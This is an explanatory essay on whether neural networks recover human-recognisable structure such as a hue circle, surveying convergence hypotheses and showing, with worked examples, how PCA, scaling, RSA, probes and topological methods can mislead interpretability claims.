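# Human-meaningful structure in neural networks and what it shows about interpretability

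## What it means for a network to recover structure that people recognise

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. Training sets the weights. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with a target (the next word of a text, the label of a photograph, sometimes the input itself) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the data, the target and the arrangement of layers, but nobody writes the specific steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output.

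An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 500-dimensional space, so a hundred inputs give a hundred points. The network's representation is the way these points encode the inputs, and its representational geometry is the pattern of distances and shapes they form. Sometimes this geometry looks familiar. For example, the points for the months of the year may form a loop with December beside January, and the points for patches of colour may form a ring in the order of a painter's colour wheel.

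Such pictures matter to interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's workings in terms that people understand. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for success. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as finer control. A ring of colours falls well short of that standard but is still evidence of something, though it is difficult to work out what.

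### Why hues form a circle

Visible light runs from wavelengths of about 400 nanometres, which look violet, to about 700, which look red. Physically, this range is a line whose ends don't meet. Isaac Newton nevertheless arranged the spectrum in a circle in his *Opticks*, and most later colour circles put the purples between violet and red. Similarity judgements also produce a circle. If people rate how alike pairs of hues look, and the hues are then laid out so that similar ones sit close together, they form a ring with red between orange and purple.

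Hues form a ring because of how the eye detects colour. The human retina has three kinds of cone cell, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths, with a good deal of overlap. The brain judges a light's colour from the relative strength of those three responses, so two physically different lights look the same if they excite the cones in the same proportions. A mixture of red and green light looks like pure yellow, which is how a screen with no yellow pixels shows yellow. A mixture of red and blue light excites the long-wave and short-wave cones strongly and the medium ones weakly, and people see magenta. No single wavelength does this, so magenta is missing from the rainbow, and the magentas and purples close the ring between red and violet. It is harder to explain why the violet end of the spectrum already looks slightly reddish. The blog post *Why is the Hue Circle...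 Circular?* tentatively suggests that the long-wave cones become a little more sensitive again at very short wavelengths.

The colour circle depends on the kind of eye as well as on light. Most birds have a fourth kind of cone, and with four responses to compare, hues would spread over a surface rather than around a ring.

Three coordinate systems for colour recur in experiments on networks, and only one of them models perception. RGB gives the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen emits, each from 0 to 1. It describes a device, though engineers chose three primaries because people have three kinds of cone cell. HSV converts these three numbers to hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the RGB numbers, and saturation measures the distance from grey. Hue is defined as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, so the hue circle is built into HSV.

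Fully saturated hues also form a closed loop in RGB, though it is less visible. From pure red, (1, 0, 0), gradually raising green leads to yellow, (1, 1, 0). Lowering red then leads to green, raising blue to cyan, lowering green to blue, raising red to magenta, and lowering blue back to red. This path follows six edges of the RGB cube. A network that receives these RGB values therefore has the loop in its inputs before it learns anything.

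CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976, is a perceptual colour space. Its coordinates are lightness, a green-to-red axis and a blue-to-yellow axis, scaled so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. The approximation works best for small differences. In RGB, pure red, green and blue are all √2 apart. In CIELAB, the distance from red to green is about 171, from red to blue about 176, and from green to blue about 259. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value in HSV, but their CIELAB lightness is about 97 and 32 out of 100, which is closer to how they look on a screen. The hues come in the same order in all these spaces, but their spacing differs, so an experiment has to examine the spacing to distinguish structure that resembles human vision from structure that resembles the pixel values.

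### Five claims that rest on one picture

Suppose a researcher passes a set of hues through a network, plots the activations of some layer, and finds the hues arranged in a ring, in the same order as on a colour wheel. People use plots like this to support at least five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The structure is present. The activations really do lie on a ring, and the plotting method did not create it.
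2. Training produced the structure. It was not already in the input, and the same network with random weights would not show it.
3. The structure matches human perception. It fits people's judgements of similarity better than it fits the obvious rivals, such as distances between RGB values.
4. The network computes with the structure. Later layers depend on an activation's position on the ring, so that moving it changes the output in the way the ring predicts.
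5. Enough of the network is like this for explanation in human terms to work in general.

The claims are ordered by how much each would contribute to interpretability, but a later claim can hold without the earlier ones. A ring could match human perception because the input already did, with training adding nothing, and a network could compute with a ring whose spacing no person would recognise. Only the first claim is about the picture alone. The others need a comparison with the input, an untrained network, human judgements, the same network after an intervention, or the rest of the network.

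Elementary probability shows how far the picture by itself should move anyone. Seeing a circle multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio

P(circle | claim) / P(circle | claim false).

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a circle if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing one if it is false. For the claim that training produced the circle, we can start from even odds. If the inputs were saturated RGB colours, which already form a loop, a circle was likely with or without training. With illustrative chances of 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06, and belief in the claim rises from 50% to about 51%. If the input instead contained no such loop, as when a network receives only words, and a circle would appear by accident one time in ten, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and belief rises from 50% to about 90%.

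The two pictures may look identical but differ in the denominator of their likelihood ratios, which depends on the input, on what an untrained network would show, and on how many layers and projections the researcher tried before choosing one to print. The conclusion also depends on the prior odds. Someone who gives the fifth claim a one in ten chance, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.5, should end at about 51%. Even that ratio would be generous for a single ring, since a mostly unintelligible network could easily contain one intelligible part.

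### Natural abstractions

Several research programmes give reasons to expect familiar structure in networks, and so to consider it more likely before examining them. The oldest of those considered here is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out on the forum LessWrong. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) started with examples from physics. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of gas, collisions scramble the detail about individual molecules, so only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume affect anything far away. Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of this sort, containing the small amount of information about a system that remains relevant at a distance.

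The hypothesis has three parts: most physical systems have such low-dimensional summaries (abstractability), these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language (human-compatibility), and a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones (convergence). Wentworth considered the hypothesis empirical and wrote that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. The project's ultimate aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form.

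In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether it would be enough for different systems to make the same predictions. Wentworth said it would not, because the hypothesis is about systems' internals, which can be quite different even when their behaviour is identical. Other readers doubted the strong form of the hypothesis. One pointed out that human brains are nearly alike, yet languages, cultures and academic fields categorise the world differently. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars and have great trouble with the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors take for granted. One commentator proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which there is a manageable number of good concepts, including ours, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", on which there is only one right set. Wentworth replied to such objections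 that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. People on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow, but anyone who does form it forms the same concept, not a slightly different version.

Colour is a difficult case for the hypothesis. A system with a black-and-white camera would form no concept of blue however long it studied the world, and the closed ring of hues depends on having three kinds of cone. If a network recovers the ring, the structure most likely comes from human vision, through cameras, screens or vocabulary that people built around it. That would support convergence between networks and people more strongly than the idea that the physical world forces the concept on any observer.

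*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the convergence part more exact. It considers two idealised reasoners who make the same predictions about an environment but explain it with different hidden variables. It proves conditions under which one reasoner can be sure of expressing its variables in terms of the other's, and shows that no more general conditions suffice without further assumptions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the variables inside a trained network meet these conditions.

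### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A second research programme starts from measurements on networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and better networks recover more of that world.

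"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two networks mainly by checking whether they place the same items close together. For each item in a set, its measure finds the k items with the nearest activations in each network and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar neighbour lists. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists for captions overlapped with a vision model's lists for the matching images. The paper suggests three possible causes: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one, and training favours simple solutions.

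They also gave a derivation, for one family of networks in an idealised world. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the similarity (the inner product) between the activations f(a) and f(b) of two observations is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is large when they occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one text, the co-occurrence probabilities are the same for images and texts, so both learners learn the same geometry. Huh and colleagues tested this with colour. They built one layout of colours from how often they occur together in a collection of small photographs, took others from language models, and found that all roughly reproduced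 the layout of CIELAB. The result bears on where a colour ring comes from and whether it matches perception, but it doesn't show whether any network uses the ring.

The weak point of the derivation is the one-to-one assumption, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. Touch can't convey colour, and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, language and vision models agreed more when the captions contained more detail. Their agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, so 0.16 would be well above chance but far from perfect agreement.

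The essay *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work that translated activations from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of examples, a finding called the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derived a test that the hypothesis could fail. If scale and the other supposed causes push models towards representing reality, and brains represent the same reality, then each cause should also make models more like brains.

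The most damaging criticism came from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026). Their paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Wider layers score higher by chance on measures that compare all the items at once. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to remove any true correspondence, repeated the whole search, and counted only similarity above the shuffled result. Most of the apparent convergence on the global measures disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near each other, but not in how near they were. The paper proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which networks converge on shared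 local neighbourhoods.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had changed both the scale and the kind of similarity measured. The local measure compared which items are related, while the global ones compared numerical distances. The researchers built a global measure of which items are related by linking all the items in each network through the shortest possible tree and counting the links that two networks share. Agreement on this measure remained after the same correction and generally grew with the models' capability. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened at both scales, and the trend with capability became flatter as the requirement became stricter.

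Two networks can both place orange between red and yellow, and both arrange the hues in a closed ring, yet disagree about every distance on that ring. The evidence for convergence supports the shared order. It gives much less support to the claim that a ring matches human perception, if that means matching the spacing of hues in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances approximate perceived differences. Successful translation between models does not change this, because a translation may stretch one space to fit another.

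Two further papers question what the convergence would be towards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the shared "Platonic object" is, and that the link between performance and similarity appears only on the neighbour measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a state responds both to horses and to cows on a dark night, it could represent horses, or it could represent horses-or-cows-at-night. Both descriptions fit the correlations, so correlations cannot be used to choose between them. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses the state to carry out a task, which is the fourth of the five claims.

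### Neural geometry

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026 by Atticus Geiger and colleagues at the interpretability research company Goodfire, calls the evidence for curved structure in networks "abundant and undeniable". Its examples include months and weekdays on loops, years on smooth curves, colours on surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness, and species on a complicated surface that follows the tree of life. The paper proposes that these shapes come from the training data. On this account, nearby months appear in similar contexts, and a network with limited capacity has to represent that regularity compactly, which it can do by arranging the months in a circle.

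Geiger and colleagues describe the geometric structures in a network as its data structures, the counterpart of lists or tables in ordinary software. They argue that nobody can follow a computation without knowing what it operates on, just as nobody could work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing about bits. With a full account of both representation and computation, they write, people could predict exactly when a model will fail. So the programme makes the claims about presence, training and use for many cases, and treats the fifth claim as a goal.

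Existing tools can hide recognisable structure. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then label each direction. Goodfire reports a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "door". The sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 directions, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "import-" and boundaries between XML tags. None of the labels was about rhyme. If this kind of splitting is common, people who rely on these dictionaries will underestimate how much recognisable structure a network has. However, a person recognised the curve as rhyme after the fact, and curves that nobody recognises are not listed as examples.

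### Structure without explanation

Sceptics accept that the shapes exist but deny that they explain much. Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains for longer. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four findings that people tend to conflate, though it does not oppose the idea of representation. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature, specific if little else makes it vary, invariant if other features don't affect it, and functional if later processing uses it.

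They measure sensitivity as I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about a feature s that the response r removes, and their example is the ripeness of apples. If every red apple in the experiment is ripe and every green one unripe, a response that tracks only colour scores a perfect 1 for ripeness. If the experiment adds a variety that stays green when ripe, and colour is held fixed, the score falls to zero. Plots of hue have the same problem. Perceived hue and pixel values are correlated in most sets of coloured patches, so a ring that appears to encode perceived hue may encode pixel values instead, and distinguishing the two requires stimuli in which they vary separately.

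A picture of a layer's activations can reveal a feature without showing whether the layer has a functional role in processing it. Pohl and colleagues mention a brain area that activity merely spills into from elsewhere. Recordings there would reveal the feature even though the area has no part in processing it. Similarly, a layer of a network can carry information simply because nothing has removed it.

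Sharkey and colleagues also describe cases in which networks solved problems in ways people would not have guessed. Some image models recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face used a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as people would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. This second case supports both sides, because the method was intelligible, but in mathematical terms that few people would have thought to look for. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis raises further doubt, since it suggests that a network can produce the right output from badly disordered internals.

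The review also distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it. Feeding in a set of hues and looking for a ring is an example of the second approach, so a success is only limited evidence about the fifth claim. The search can find only the concept it started with, and even many successes would give no estimate of how much of the network those concepts leave unexplained.

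## How the geometry is measured, and how the measures mislead

Nobody can see points in a space of 500 dimensions, so researchers compress a layer's activations into a two-dimensional plot, or compute numbers from the distances between them. Every method keeps some properties of the points and discards others, so a ring in the plot may come from the network, its input or the method.

Six colours are enough to show the problem. Suppose one network has learned to space pure red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta evenly around a circle of radius 1. A second network has learned nothing and passes on the RGB values it receives, with red at (1, 0, 0), yellow at (1, 1, 0) and so on. In both networks, the distance between the hues in each of the 15 possible pairs depends only on how many steps apart they are on the colour wheel.

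| Position on the ring | Pairs | Distance on the learned circle | Distance in raw RGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps apart | 6 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Opposite | 3 | 2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

A measure that could settle whether training produced the ring would have to distinguish these two networks. Several of the standard ones can't.

### Flattening the points into a picture

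Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common way to draw the picture. The first principal component, as Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define it, is the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that captures the most of the remaining variance. To compute them, a researcher puts the activations in a matrix X with one row per input, subtracts each column's average, and forms the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n. The components are its eigenvectors, the directions v that C stretches without turning:

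C vₖ = λₖ vₖ

The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along component k, and λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is that component's share of the total variance. The familiar plot shows the first two components against each other.

Two components contain all the variance for the network with the learned circle, but only 89% for the network that copies RGB, whose plot is a regular hexagon. The other 11% is a zigzag along the line from black to white, because yellow, cyan and magenta each have two channels on, while red, green and blue each have one. The flat plots leave out this zigzag, so both networks appear to have the same colour circle.

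Multidimensional scaling starts from distances instead of coordinates, so it also works for human similarity ratings. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set out the classical version. It takes the table D₂ of squared distances between n items and converts it to a table of inner products,

S = −½ H D₂ H, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

Multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column average to zero. The method then factors S as UΛUᵀ and uses the first two columns of UΛ^½ as coordinates. If the distances are straight-line distances, the result is the same picture PCA gives, perhaps rotated or reflected.

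Ratings rarely behave like distances, since a person who scores one pair 8 and another pair 4 need not find the first pair twice as different. In 1962 Roger Shepard published a nonmetric version that relies only on the order of the ratings. Joseph Kruskal then supplied a measure of how badly a picture fits, called stress:

stress = √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the picture, and the d̂ᵢⱼ are the numbers closest to those distances that follow the order of the ratings. In the six-hue example, the RGB distances come in the same order as the distances on the circle, so a regular hexagon has zero stress for both networks and the 11% zigzag disappears.

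### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) skips the picture. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe three steps. A researcher computes the distance between every pair of stimuli in each system, scores how well one system's table predicts the other's, and then tests statistically whether one candidate model predicts better than another. The two systems can be a brain and a network, or a network and a set of human ratings, because nobody has to match a unit in one with a unit in the other. A common score is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank and correlates the ranks:

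ρ = cov(rank a, rank b) / (sd(rank a) · sd(rank b))

The distances have the same rank order for the learned circle and the raw RGB values, so ρ is exactly 1. RSA with this score cannot distinguish a learned hue circle from a copy of the input. An ordinary correlation of the distances themselves is 0.98, and a little noise would hide the difference from 1.

The comparison with human perception has a similar problem. The six hues are unevenly spaced in CIELAB. Cyan and blue are neighbours on the ring but have a CIELAB distance of about 169, while yellow and cyan are two steps apart on the ring but have a distance of only about 112. As a result, the Spearman correlation with CIELAB distances is about 0.68 for both networks. Reporting this as partial agreement with human perception would be misleading, because the raw pixel values achieve the same score.

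Partial correlation is the standard correction when the researcher knows which rival geometry to worry about. If a is the network's table, b the perceptual table and c the RGB table, then

ρ(a,b | c) = [ρ(a,b) − ρ(a,c) ρ(b,c)] / √[(1 − ρ(a,c)²)(1 − ρ(b,c)²)]

Partial correlation measures the agreement between network and perception that remains after removing what both share with RGB. If a network correlates at 0.80 with perception and 0.90 with RGB, and perception and RGB correlate at 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.15. But with the six hues and the learned circle, ρ(a,c) is 1 and the formula gives 0/0. No statistic can separate two geometries that rank the pairs of stimuli identically, so the experiment needs different colours. Partial correlation also removes only the geometry the researcher controls for, and only the part linearly related to the other two.

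Two further methods compare the shapes themselves. Procrustes alignment rotates, reflects, shifts and rescales one set of points until it lies as close as possible to another. With both sets centred, it minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − s R yᵢ‖²

over the scale s and the rotation or reflection R. What remains, as a share of the total squared length, measures the mismatch. Between the learned circle and raw RGB, the remainder is 11%, exactly the black-to-white zigzag. So Procrustes detects a difference that rank-based RSA misses, although it does not reveal which of the two shapes came from training.

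Procrustes and RSA both require the researcher to know which point in one system corresponds to which point in the other. Gromov–Wasserstein matching does not. It takes the distance tables A and B of the two systems and looks for the matching T, where Tᵢⱼ is the weight with which item i in one system goes with item j in the other, that minimises

Σ (Aᵢₖ − Bⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ

over all combinations of items. If the best matching pairs red with red and blue with blue, the relations among the colours were enough to identify them without labels. This is a demanding test, but it fails on a perfectly even ring. Six rotations and six reflections of the hexagon preserve every distance, so matching red with green costs nothing. The uneven spacing in CIELAB removes this ambiguity. An algorithm can also settle on a poor matching, because the problem has many local optima.

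### Probes and holes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe predicts the property as a weighted sum, ŷ = w·a + b, where a is the activation. This works badly for hue in degrees, because 359 and 0 are neighbouring hues but distant numbers. A circular probe instead predicts the cosine and sine of the hue angle with two weighted sums and converts them back to an angle.

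Probes test whether information is available in a simple form. But with 500 dimensions and only six hues, some weighted sum of the dimensions will almost always fit any set of targets exactly, even random ones, so a probe is informative only when it predicts hues it was not trained on. A circular probe can pass even this test on raw RGB values, without any network. It recovers the six hues exactly and all the saturated hues between them to within about a degree. Successful decoding also doesn't show that later layers use the information.

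According to Schütt and colleagues, a linear decoder reveals one projection of the geometry, whereas the full distance table captures what is available in any linear projection, provided that the noise is equal in all directions. That is a good reason to prefer RSA over a single probe. But distance tables can miss how points are connected. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023) illustrates this with 40 points on a figure of eight. The distance tables are nearly the same whether the curve crosses itself or its two strands narrowly miss each other. Lin sets the smallest distances to zero and the largest to a maximum to emphasise which points are neighbours.

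Persistent homology tests for a hole directly. It connects every pair of points closer than some distance ε, fills in every triangle whose three sides are connected, and repeats this as ε grows. A hole appears when the connections close into a ring and disappears when triangles fill the ring in. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ε is more likely to be real. The hole appears at ε = 1 both on the learned circle and in raw RGB, and closes at 1.73 on the learned circle and 1.41 in raw RGB. Persistent homology can therefore show that the hues form a closed loop rather than an open arc, but it finds a loop in both networks. It also doesn't use the colour labels, so it would still find a loop if the colours around the ring were in a scrambled order.

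### Arches and waves that the method creates

Some curves appear in these pictures whenever the data form a smooth sequence. Diaconis and colleagues studied an especially simple case, points evenly spaced along a straight line. If all the distances are accurate, classical scaling returns the line. In many applications, however, only the distances between nearby points mean much. To model this, they replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d for near points and levels off for far ones, and applied the centring step to that table. For a point at position x between 0 and 1, the first two coordinates are then approximately proportional to

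sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

One coordinate mostly rises along the line, while the other rises to the middle and falls again. Plotted together, they make a horseshoe.

"Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods" analyzes 669 votes in the 2005 United States House of Representatives. It measures the distance between two of 401 members by how often they disagreed. Multidimensional scaling of these distances produced two horseshoes, one for each party. The order of members along each curve was informative, since it largely agreed with independent ratings of how liberal they were. But according to the paper's analysis, the bend needs no political explanation. Ecologists, archaeologists and psychologists have found the same shape in their own data.

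A horseshoe of wavelengths or years could easily be mistaken for most of a circle. A researcher can tell them apart by checking the original distance between the first and last items. These items are neighbours on a ring but the most dissimilar pair in the straight-line model.

Accumulated random noise also produces these curves. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. They proved that in a long walk, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The position along component k at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, the first two components trace a parabola, and other pairs trace looping patterns called Lissajous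 curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. A directionless process would therefore also trace a smooth curve, with most of its variance in two components.

Neuroscientists met the problem in recordings over time. Dyer and Kording discuss work by Maxwell Shinn, who showed that PCA yields oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are brief and slightly shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for the shifts. If neuron i responds with the same bump z(t) as the others but shifted by a small time τᵢ, then its response is approximately

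aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component shaped like its rate of change, and further terms add more waves.

A similar artefact occurs in closed sequences, and it matters more for colour. Suppose a network's activations for saturated hues vary smoothly, and the similarity of two activations depends only on the angle between their hues. Each row of the similarity table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. If similarity falls steadily with angle, the pair that explains the most variance is cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the hue angle. The PCA plot is therefore a perfect circle, even though the actual curve may wind through dozens of dimensions. The variance outside the first two components shows how much of the curve the plot leaves out.

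Even when these results make a curve's shape unsurprising, the point where it turns can be informative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* pointed out that when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed. The second then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in time.

### When similarity and computation come apart

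In the six-hue example, two systems agree because the stimuli make two different properties vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022) that the same thing can happen with large networks and with brains. They trained one image classifier on photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position revealed the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified almost perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was absent, so they had learned to rely on it alone.

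In one condition, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the normal network's activations also had pixels far apart in the image. On images containing the pixel, the RSA score between the network trained with these positions and the normal one was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was well below that when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances or related in reverse. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

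They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small patch instead of the pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' distance table as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

The last study partly answers the objection that nobody finds such convenient pixels in real data. The researchers placed the pixels using only the category hierarchy, with animate things nearer to each other than to inanimate ones, and faces nearer to faces than to bodies. That was enough to match human brain responses as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions did significantly worse. Any property that follows the hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could therefore raise the score. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that such confounds caused the similarities in earlier studies.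 They also say they are criticising the inferences people draw from RSA, and they recommend the method for testing specific hypotheses.

Confounds are easier to control in experiments with colours than in experiments with photographs. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the usual corrections fail when the confound is unknown or runs through the whole dataset. With uniform patches of colour, the main confound is the RGB values, which are known exactly, so a researcher can choose patches to control for them.

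A different bias affects what a PCA plot makes visible. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 binary digits to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in its last hidden layer each feature explained:

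R² = 1 − Σ ‖φᵢ − W fᵢ‖² / Σ ‖φᵢ‖²

Here φᵢ is the activation for input i with the average subtracted, fᵢ is the feature's value and W is the best linear prediction. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. In a plot of the first two components, the points fell into two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature had almost no visible effect.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap vanished only when the researchers also counted every pattern of the four digits as part of the hard feature, since a network can encode a complicated feature in many ways. The general pattern held across several kinds of network, though it was weaker or reversed for some combinations of network and task.

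Hue is easy to compute from saturated RGB values, so a ring of hues would tend to dominate a plot of the first few components. Structure that is equally important to the network's output but harder to compute might not appear at all. If researchers mostly look at those components, they'll tend to find simple, recognisable structure and overestimate how much of the network is that easy to understand.

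The sharpest separation of similarity from computation comes from Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They analysed networks with two layers and no nonlinear function, where the hidden activation is h = W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the output is the same for every input, but the table of similarities between hidden activations changes from

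XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X.

For example, if Q stretches one axis of a colour ring by a factor of ten, the ring becomes almost a line, and the next layer divides by ten along that axis. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a different function with identical hidden activations. Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom there is by building a network that performed a task about a hierarchy of items perfectly while its hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set.

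Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, and the same analysis helps explain why. Solutions to a task that keep the hidden activations and output weights as small as possible all share one similarity table, which the training data determine. Solutions with the smallest weights overall also share one, but it is usually different. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to random noise in the weights favours the small-activation solutions, whereas robustness to noise in the input and good performance on new data do not. So we can learn more about the task from the geometry when something in training, such as a penalty on large weights, favours solutions with small weights or activations. Without evidence of that, comparing two networks' geometry doesn't establish whether they have similar functions.

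### Baselines and recovery tests

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis. Of the 720 ways to assign six colour names to six points on a ring, 12 preserve the order around it, so random labels give a perfect colour circle one time in 60. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. If a researcher looks at 20 independent projections of six random hues, there is about a 29% chance that at least one shows a perfect ring order. The shuffled analysis must therefore repeat the whole search for the best layer and projection, as Gröger and colleagues did when they compared networks with each other. Shuffling tests whether a ring could have arisen by chance, but it can't rule out that the network copied the ring from its input, because a copied ring also scores better than the shuffled versions.

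Running the same stimuli through the same network with random weights controls for the input. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear probe could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. If an untrained network shows a ring as clearly as the trained one does, there is no evidence that training produced it, although the trained network may still use it.

Comparisons with people also need an upper limit, called the noise ceiling, because people disagree with each other and no model can predict their noise. In one experiment, 30 people saw the same sets of three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out in each set. The majority choice of 29 people predicted the remaining person's choice only 67.8% of the time. A score of 67% on this task may look mediocre, but it would be almost as good as a model could achieve.

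Conclusions should also hold for stimuli that the experiment didn't include. Schütt and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the participants and stimuli at hand. They found that resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times, and that the variance is closer to

2(σ²ₚ + σ²ₛ) − σ²ₚₛ,

where the terms are the estimates from resampling participants, stimuli and both. They checked their methods on simulated data from a known network, where they could verify the answer. For colour, this means treating the hues as a sample, and six hues are a very small one.

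A model recovery test checks whether an analysis can identify the right model when it is among the candidates. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran one with 20 vision networks and the odd-one-out task. They first fitted a linear transformation to each network's activations to predict about 4.5 million human choices. Then they used each network in turn to generate artificial choices, as variable as human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best, but even with millions of choices it did so less than 80% of the time, against 5% by chance. The errors systematically favoured some networks.

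Much of the trouble came from the fitted transformation, which changes each network's geometry and makes different networks look more alike. Without it, networks predict human judgements less well, but the score reflects their actual geometry. Stretching a network's colour space to fit human judgements involves the same trade-off.

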